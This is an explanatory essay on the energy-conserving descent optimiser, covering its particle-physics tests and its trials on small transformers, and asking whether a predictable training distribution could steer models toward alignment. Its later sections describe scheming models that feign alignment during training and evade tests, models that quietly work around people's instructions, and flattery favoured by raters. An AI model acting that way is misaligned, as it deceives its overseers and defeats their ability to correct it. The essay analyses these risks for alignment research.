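Differences between seeds are a practical problem in particle physics. Physicists often train a classifier to distinguish real collisions from simulated ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an event a probability $p$ of being real, then $p/(1-p)$ estimates how many times as common such events are in reality as in the simulation. Physicists use this ratio to correct the simulation. For $p=0.60$ the ratio is 1.50, but if another seed gives $p=0.61$, the ratio is 1.56. To reduce this noise, they usually average many networks, which takes a lot of computation.

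De Luca, Nachman and colleagues expected ECD to reduce the noise, since a high $\eta$ should concentrate the results near the minimum. They tested the constant-speed version on electron–positron collisions recorded by the ALEPH experiment at CERN. Each classifier received one number per collision, describing how the outgoing particles spread out. They trained ten small networks with each optimiser and measured how far the estimated ratios were from those in the data.

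The table shows the mean error in thousandths, followed by the standard deviation between networks. The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for Adam on the original network but only four step sizes for ECD.

| Network | ECD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48 ± 0.29 | 2.59 ± 0.27 |
| Wider | 1.58 ± 0.18 | 3.23 ± 0.19 |
| Deeper | 1.87 ± 0.58 | 2.72 ± 0.42 |

ECD reduced the average error by 31 to 51 per cent. The spread between runs was about the same for both optimisers on the first two networks, and somewhat larger for ECD on the deeper one. ECD had a clearly smaller spread only when compared with Adam at its default settings, which gave 3.20 ± 0.87 on the original network.

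These standard deviations measure how much the networks' overall errors varied. They don't measure how much the predictions differed, because two networks can have the same error but be wrong about different collisions. In a plot of the estimated ratios, however, the variation with ECD was small compared with the statistical uncertainty of the data, while with Adam this was not true everywhere.

A second test used simulated jets, sprays of particles from proton collisions. The researchers drew the events from models with known probability densities, so they knew the true ratio for each one. They compared ECD with Adam in six set-ups that differed in the loss function and the final layer, and trained 100 networks per optimiser in each. Adam used the best of four learning rates. ECD had the lower average error in all six, though in one the difference was only 0.401 against 0.402. ECD's largest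 advantage was 0.407 against 0.432. The standard deviations were again nearly the same, 0.004 to 0.007 for ECD and 0.005 to 0.006 for Adam.

These experiments are good evidence that ECD can be more accurate than Adam on small networks of this kind, but weaker evidence that it makes the outcome more predictable. They do not test mixing, because the researchers turned off the random turns and, in the jet experiment, stopped each run when the loss on held-out data had not improved for ten passes through the data.

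### Rotations inside a transformer

Earlier work had found that ECD was worse than adaptive optimisers such as Adam at training transformers, the networks behind most language models. Silverstein and colleagues attribute this to the rotational symmetry of the attention heads.

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query $q=W_Qx$, a key $k=W_Kx$ and a value $v=W_Vx$. Here $x$ is the token's signal and the $W$s are matrices of trainable weights. The attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ is proportional to $e^{q_i\cdot k_j}$, apart from a scaling factor in the exponent. The head averages the values, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$.

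The dot product $q\cdot k$ depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so if training rotates all the queries and keys together, the attention stays the same. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6, and after a quarter turn they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), with the same dot product. Similarly, rotating the values has no effect if $W_O$ reverses the rotation.

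In the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, these vectors have 64 dimensions, so there are $64\times63/2=2{,}016$ independent rotations. Each of the 144 heads has one set for queries and keys and another for values and outputs, giving the total of 580,608.

To show how the conserved angular momentum slows the descent, Silverstein and colleagues split the energy roughly as

$$E\sim\tfrac12m\,v_\perp^2+\frac{J^2}{2mR^2}$$

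where $J$ is the angular momentum, $R$ measures the size of the weights, and $v_\perp$ is the speed in all other directions. The larger the second term, the less energy remains for movement that lowers the loss. The conserved quantities also hinder mixing.

Adam does not preserve this symmetry, because it scales the step for each parameter separately and a rotation mixes the parameters. If the explanation is right, removing the symmetry should help ECD but not Adam.

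### Random biases in attention

The untrained biases that Silverstein and colleagues used to remove the symmetry consist of a vector $b_Q$ for the queries and another, $b_V$, for the values. With $b_Q$ added to every query, the exponent in the attention formula becomes

$$(q_i+b_Q)\cdot k_j=q_i\cdot k_j+b_Q\cdot k_j$$

Rotating the queries and keys now changes the second term, because $b_Q$ doesn't rotate with them. A fixed bias would still leave symmetry under rotations around it, so they drew new biases from a bell curve for each minibatch. After training, the model uses the average biases.

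They trained 124-million-parameter models on 500 million tokens of educational web text. The table shows the loss on held-out text for the better of two seeds. SOAP is a variant of Adam that first rotates its coordinates based on the gradients.

| Optimiser | Standard attention | Random biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

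The biases helped every optimiser except AdamW, which they made worse. With slightly different biases, ECD's mean loss over four seeds fell from 3.88 to 3.39, which means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 2.1 to 3.4 per cent. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.07 to 0.02, though four seeds are too few to measure it well.

### Is symmetry the main obstacle?

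The improvement with random biases fits the explanation, but three other results in the same paper make it less convincing.

These models used PReLU, a version of ReLU with a trainable slope. When Silverstein and colleagues switched to GELU, a smooth function that is more common in GPT-2, ECD's mean loss fell to 3.17 without any biases. Adding the biases lowered it by only 0.03, even with the best bias setting for each seed. The attention heads have the same rotational symmetry with either function, so the symmetry alone can't explain why ECD did so badly with PReLU. The paper reports how much the biases changed the other optimisers' losses with GELU, but not the losses themselves, so it isn't clear whether ECD was competitive.

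Silverstein and colleagues also tried trainable biases, which can rotate with the queries and keys and so restore the symmetry. ECD still reached a loss of 3.36, practically the same as its 3.37 with random biases. They acknowledge that when an optimiser does equally well with both kinds, the main benefit may come from having biases at all. With trainable biases, AdamW's loss fell to 3.00, the lowest of any PReLU model they tested. ECD therefore matches the loss AdamW reached with standard attention, but not AdamW's best.

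The third result is that rotation took up little energy in models without biases. It made up less than 0.4 per cent of the velocity of the query and key weights, and 11 to 14 per cent for the value and output weights. Velocities in perpendicular directions combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so even a 14 per cent share leaves 99 per cent of the speed for other directions. In models with random biases, the shares were no lower. Rotation affects the output in those models, so it is no longer wasted, but recovering 1 per cent of the speed could hardly account for such a large improvement. Poor mixing remains a possible explanation, but the experiments did not measure it directly.

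### Effects on behaviour

A lower loss did not reliably make the models better at reasoning. Silverstein and colleagues gave them short puzzles, such as continuing a sequence of letters or recalling a fact from earlier in the text, and checked whether the right token was among the model's top five predictions. Across 12 comparisons, the biases raised ECD's score by an average of 4.8 percentage points (standard deviation 8.8), which was not statistically significant. Each answer was worth 4 to 7 points, so most of the changes came from one or two answers.

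The query bias did consistently affect what the models attended to. The extra term multiplies the attention to a token by $e^{b_Q\cdot k_j}$, whatever the query is, so a model can learn to attend more to some kinds of token by aligning their keys with the bias. In one head, the most strongly favoured tokens included "Given" and "Considering", and the least favoured were fragments such as "oll". The 12 ECD models examined all favoured words that often start sentences. The models with the largest gains on the puzzles tended to favour punctuation too, but this correlation comes from very few models.

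Silverstein and colleagues say their samples are small because their resources were limited. They leave larger models to future work, some of which the AI Security Institute's grant may support. They trained their models on about four tokens of text per parameter. To test whether ECD's distribution holds for language models, researchers would also need many more seeds. If two kinds of solution had predicted odds of 1.93 to 1, four runs would all end in the more common kind almost a fifth of the time.

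## Would a known distribution help steer models toward aligned solutions?

The experiments with ECD measured accuracy, loss and the spread between runs, but did not test whether a model was aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now funding research on that question through a grant to Silverstein and Ganguli. The grant comes from the Alignment Project, an international fund that drew more than 800 applications for its first round. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

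Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test ECD at a larger scale and see whether their change to attention heads still helps. They will also examine whether a predictable optimiser gives developers practical control. The AI Security Institute gives the example of "steering training toward more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". The closest published work so far is the study of random biases in small transformers, for which Silverstein and colleagues credit other funders.

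AISI's example relies on the claims that misaligned solutions tend to be simpler than aligned ones and that an optimiser with a known distribution could still favour the more complex, aligned ones.

### Why the misaligned solution might be simpler

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue for the first claim. Developers align models mostly by choosing their training data, such as examples of good answers or people's preferences between two answers. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine thousands of pages of such data that together specify one ideal way of behaving, so that only the aligned model reaches the lowest possible loss. To behave that way, a network may have to represent many special rules, edge cases and moral distinctions, while a cruder strategy that complies on most of the training data could need far fewer effective parameters.

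The free energy implies that the posterior can put more weight on a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss until there are enough training examples. So training on a finite amount of data may produce a simplified version of aligned behaviour, even if the data specify that behaviour perfectly. Compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make this worse, because compression also gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

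Training data can also contain real patterns that nobody wants a model to act on. For example, a very capable model might learn that people make worse decisions than it does, and work around their instructions without openly refusing them.

The free energy describes a Bayesian posterior, not SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that SGD moves between solutions during training much as the posterior does when $n$ grows. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to do linear regression on examples in the prompt. The runs first approached a solution with a lower estimated learning coefficient, then moved to one with a higher estimate. This is the predicted order, though other theories of training predict it too. In this experiment the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one had memorised the training tasks, so simpler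 solutions are not always worse.

*Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* makes a more technical objection, that researchers often measure interesting quantities in trained networks and then wrongly assume that singular learning theory explains them. Vaintrob would rather describe the measurements in general physics terms, such as free energy and heat capacity.

*You Are What You Eat* is a position paper, and it makes a plausible case that the problem could occur. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs or compare the learning coefficients of an aligned and a misaligned model.

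### An illustration with invented numbers

If the simple solution has a slightly higher loss, we can use ECD to act on the difference. Suppose a network has 200 parameters and the loss offset $F_0$ is set to 1 below the lowest reachable loss. A simple, misaligned solution has an excess loss of 0.05, so its loss gap is 1.05. A complex, aligned solution has an excess loss of 0.02 and a gap of 1.02, but its volume is smaller by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. To simplify the calculation, we treat each solution as a region of constant loss.

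The probability of each region is its volume times ECD's density, so the odds in favour of the complex solution are

$$\frac{P_{\text{complex}}}{P_{\text{simple}}}=e^{-10}\left(\frac{1.05}{1.02}\right)^{100\eta}\approx e^{\,2.90\,\eta-10}$$

| Concentration exponent $\eta$ | More likely solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple | 1,200 to 1 |
| 2 | simple | 67 to 1 |
| 3 | simple | 3.7 to 1 |
| 4 | complex | 4.9 to 1 |
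| 5 | complex | 89 to 1 |

The complex solution becomes the likelier one when $\eta$ exceeds about 3.45. In general, for volumes $V_s$ and $V_c$ and losses $F_s$ and $F_c$, the threshold is

$$\eta^*=\frac{2\ln(V_s/V_c)}{d\,\ln\!\big((F_s-F_0)/(F_c-F_0)\big)}$$

If the two solutions are bowl-shaped basins and the same difference in volume comes from their curvatures, $\eta-1$ replaces $\eta$ in the odds and the threshold rises to 4.45.

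The loss offset has a similar effect. If $F_0$ is only 0.1 below the minimum, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.12, and the complex solution is favoured by more than 200,000 to 1 even at $\eta=1$. But Sun and colleagues warn that ECD is sensitive to the choice of $F_0$. If $F_0$ were 0.03 above the minimum, the particle would slow to a stop before its loss was low enough to reach the complex solution.

These odds also assume that the particle mixes, and raising $\eta$ makes that harder. If the loss gap on the ridge between the two solutions is twice the gap at the bottom, the earlier rough calculation at $\eta=3.45$ gives a factor of about $10^{-74}$ for the chance of finding the particle near the ridge. The particle would then stay in whichever solution it reached first.

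ECD favours lower loss, but so does a posterior when there are more training examples, and so does Langevin sampling at a lower temperature. ECD adds a formula for how strong the preference is, which a developer can use to set $\eta$ only if the volumes are known.

Favouring low loss also helps only if the aligned solution has the lower loss. If the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer flattery, a flattering model will have a lower loss than an honest one, and a larger $\eta$ will make the flattering model more likely.

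### When both solutions have the same loss

If both solutions have the same loss, the ratio of their gaps is 1, and raising it to any power still gives 1. The simple solution is then favoured by 22,000 to 1, whatever the values of $\eta$ and $F_0$.

This case includes deceptive alignment, or scheming, which is one of the most serious worries about advanced AI. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a network may learn to search for good outputs itself, for example by planning, instead of memorising what to do in each situation. Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its own objective has to agree with the training loss only on the training data. If it also understands that it is being trained, it may behave as though it were aligned so that training does not change its objective.

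A schemer that gives exactly the same answers as an aligned model throughout training has the same loss, so ECD's density is the same for both.

In practice the losses might differ slightly, and in a large network a tiny difference could matter a lot. With a billion parameters, $\eta=2$ and a loss gap of about 1, a difference of one millionth in the loss changes the odds by a factor of about $e^{1000}$. But it isn't clear which model this would favour. The schemer may do slightly worse because it uses some capacity to decide when to pretend, or slightly better because it gives the answers that raters reward even when they are wrong. The volumes of the two kinds of model could also differ by a factor much larger than $e^{1000}$.

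### Counting arguments about scheming

Among networks with equal loss, then, ECD's odds depend only on volume. Alignment researchers have debated a related question for years, which is whether schemers outnumber aligned models among the networks that do well in training.

The modern version of the idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out the counting argument. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well in training helps it survive and pursue that goal later. On this argument, there are "more" schemers that get high reward, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without some reason to think training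 avoids them all, the possibility deserves to be taken seriously.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training data perfectly. Almost all of them give nonsense on the remaining problems, yet trained networks do learn to add.

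They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to prefer one. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50 per cent chance. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with a puzzle about a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random. The post does accept that not knowing what goals AI systems will develop is a reason for uncertainty.

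Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate "goal" that one could fill in at random. They see a goal as a convenient summary of behaviour, so they think we should look at which behaviours training produces. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference. Their essay puts the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

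The main reply is that we should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions. A simple function has many more parameter settings than a complicated one, so this count doesn't predict that networks fail to generalise. Hubinger made this argument in the discussion of the essay, and Steven Byrnes developed it with an example. The instruction "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than "the goal is" followed by whatever is in memory. Each bit that a specification leaves free doubles the number of complete programs that satisfy it, so counting programs is equivalent to measuring simplicity. If specifying helpfulness takes 30 more bits than leaving the goal open, there are about a billion times as many programs with an arbitrary goal.

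Byrnes accepts that deception also needs long-term planning and extra computation, which makes it less likely. But he thinks a powerful AI system would already have those abilities, so it doesn't matter that they are rare among networks in general.

Another participant in the discussion objected that if networks are weighted by simplicity, counting them adds little to the argument. If a biased coin lands on heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost every possible value for its probability of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The argument about scheming therefore depends on how likely training is to produce networks with different goals, which neither side has measured.

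The success of deep learning refutes a confident argument from the number of functions, but it is weaker evidence against the hazy version. Before anyone had trained a large network, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, though not to treat it as certain.

This dispute also matters outside the field. TurnTrout, who wrote a memo prompted by a draft of the essay, worries that some policy proposals reaching Washington rest on unsound arguments.

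### Path dependence

Both sides of the debate also need a view on how much the course of training matters. Training is path-dependent if the final behaviour depends on what the network learned first, as well as on the loss and volume of each possible solution. For instance, a model might acquire the goal of helping users before it can recognise that it is in training, and would then have no reason to deceive anyone once it can. If it had first acquired some other goal, recognising that it is in training could lead it to hide that goal. We can't find out which of these happens more often by counting the finished networks.

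| Argument | Distribution it assumes | Role of path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict counting | Every goal compatible with high reward is equally likely | None |
| Hazy counting | No definite one, but scheming gets substantial probability | Leaves it open |
| Counting programs (Byrnes) | Goals are likely in proportion to the programs that have them | Little |
| Belrose and Pope | Training strongly favours networks that generalise as people want | Leaves it open |
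| Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues | A posterior that shifts from simple to accurate solutions | Training may stop at the simple solution |
| ECD after mixing | A power of the loss gap, equal for equal losses | None |

Image classifiers commit to a region of parameter space early in training, which suggests that their final parameters depend strongly on the path training takes. It is unknown whether goals work the same way. The AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether models form most of their goal-like representations during critical periods.

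The last row of the table implies that if schemers filled more of the low-loss space than aligned models, ECD would produce more schemers. Belrose and Pope object to counting arguments, pointing out that dice obey the principle of indifference only because people design them to. A fully mixed ECD run would also obey it by design, since it gives equal volumes of parameter space equal probability among networks with the same loss. Their objection would therefore not apply to ECD, provided that we count volume and not functions or goals.

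Ordinary training might do better than that. Peleg and Hein found that SGD reached much higher test accuracy than randomly chosen networks that also fitted the training data. If SGD is similarly biased toward good behaviour, replacing it with an optimiser that samples by volume would remove that bias, but the switch would help if SGD favours bad behaviour. Their experiments involved 16 images of digits, so they don't show whether SGD has either bias when training language models.

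### What could still separate the two solutions

Developers would have three ways to change the odds when the losses are equal. They could change the data, the architecture or the loss.

New data can help distinguish the two solutions if it includes cases in which they behave differently. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* noted that moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. In the illustration, suppose both solutions start with a loss gap of 1. If the simple solution now has an extra loss of 2 on 2 per cent of the examples, its average loss rises by 0.04. The complex solution then becomes more likely than the simple one when $\eta$ exceeds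 about 2.55.

The agent in the game couldn't know that it was in training, but a schemer that can recognise training would also give the right answers to the new examples. So the data would have to include situations in which the schemer wrongly believed it was free to misbehave, and these get harder to construct as models get better at telling tests from real use.

Changing the architecture could change how much volume each solution has. Some architectures favour simple functions much more than others do, so in principle one could look for a design in which aligned behaviour needs fewer parameters to be set precisely. But identifying that design would require estimating the volumes, and a change that favours complex functions in general would also favour complex misaligned ones.

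The most direct option is to add a term to the loss. Suppose that $M(\theta)$ measures how misaligned a network is and $c$ is the weight we give it. ECD's density becomes

$$p(\theta)\propto\big(F(\theta)+c\,M(\theta)-F_0\big)^{-\eta d/2}$$

With 200 parameters, $\eta=2$ and a loss gap of 1 for both solutions, the added penalty has to raise the simple solution's loss by only about 0.051 to overcome its advantage in volume. A known distribution would be most useful for steering here, because developers could use it to calculate how strong the penalty has to be.

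Success then depends on $M$, which the optimiser must be able to calculate from the network and which must have a gradient that training can follow. $M$ must also differ between an aligned and a misaligned model that give the same answers, so it would probably have to be based on the network's internal activations. If $M$ were imperfect, the optimiser would favour any network that scored well on it, including some misaligned ones. A developer who had a reliable measure could also use it with Adam, or reject the models that failed it.

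### Training several models and testing them

Any benefit from a known distribution has to be compared with that of retraining until a model passes a test, which developers can do without knowing the distribution. Suppose that 5 per cent of runs produce a misaligned model, and that the test catches 90 per cent of misaligned models and passes every aligned one. Retraining until a model passes reduces the chance of ending up with a misaligned model to about 0.5 per cent, and takes only 1.05 runs on average.

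If the test catches no schemers, as might happen when they are capable, the risk stays at 5 per cent no matter how many models developers train. The distribution then matters a great deal, because a developer who knew that one run in a million produced a schemer could decide very differently from one who knew that half did.

A known density might also help estimate how often rare outcomes occur. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 runs, one would need about 30,000 runs. A sampler could instead oversample the rare region and correct for this afterwards, as the Wang–Landau algorithm does. But it would need a way to detect misaligned networks, so the method would have difficulty in the same case as the test. It could still work for faults that are rare but easy to detect, such as a particular kind of harmful answer.

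Researchers might get around this by studying small models, whose goals are easier to examine, and then using the formula to predict what larger ones will do. In the illustration, suppose the network grows from 200 to 2,000 parameters while both losses stay the same. If the simple solution's advantage in volume grows from $e^{10}$ to $e^{100}$, the threshold for $\eta$ stays at 3.45. If the advantage stays at $e^{10}$, the threshold falls to 0.345, so the complex solution wins at every value of $\eta$ that ECD uses. If the advantage grows to $e^{200}$, the threshold doubles to 6.9. The density formula is the same at every size, but it doesn't specify how the volumes change. De Luca and colleagues also leave for future work how ECD's settings should change with problem size.

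A third possible benefit is fewer surprises between runs. Developers can fine-tune many copies of a model, but they may be able to pretrain their largest one only once. The AI Security Institute wants forecasts that allow people to intervene "before harm is done and before money is spent", and by the time a finished model can be tested, the money for training it has been spent. But even an exactly known distribution can be too wide to predict the result of a single run, just as nobody can predict the next throw of a fair coin. In the particle-physics tests by De Luca and colleagues, ECD improved accuracy more clearly than it reduced the spread between runs.

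Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that trial and error won't be enough. Engineers built steam engines for decades without much theory, but as pressures rose, accidents led governments to investigate, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. They expect AI systems to need theory in the same way once they operate far outside the conditions of their training. The comparison supports research into how training works in general, not ECD in particular, and their own focus is on how data shape a model's internal structure.

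### Limits of predictable training

A predictable optimiser may reliably produce misaligned models. Predictability would still be useful if developers learned of the misalignment in advance and changed the data or cancelled the run. If they didn't, it could be worse than ordinary training. Differences between models trained with different seeds are one of the few visible signs that the data leave something important undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues discovered many hidden differences by comparing such models. An optimiser that reached the same misaligned solution every time would give every model the same fault and remove this warning.

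Later stages of training are another problem. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and training reinforces whatever earns a high reward. Each stage has its own loss, so a known distribution over pretrained models only describes where the next stage starts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning, which suggests that safety fine-tuning makes only shallow changes. If developers also used ECD for fine-tuning, a run long enough to mix would erase much of the pretraining, and the formula wouldn't describe the result of a shorter run.

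Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model's actions determine what data it sees next. If the environment and the reward never change, the average reward is still a fixed function of the parameters, and one could write down an ECD density for it. But the algorithm would have to estimate that average from a limited number of attempts, and errors in the estimate could shift the distribution it converges on, as minibatches do. If the developers update the reward as the model improves, there is no fixed function and so no fixed density.

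Finally, research on better optimisers can speed up AI in general. Silverstein and colleagues open their paper on transformers by saying that they want to "further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence". ECD needs less memory than Adam, so if it trained large models equally well, developers would have a financial reason to adopt it. That would help a safety method based on ECD to spread, but it would also make capable models cheaper to train, whether or not anyone had learned to steer them. Both effects are probably small for now, because Silverstein and colleagues have tried ECD only on small transformers.
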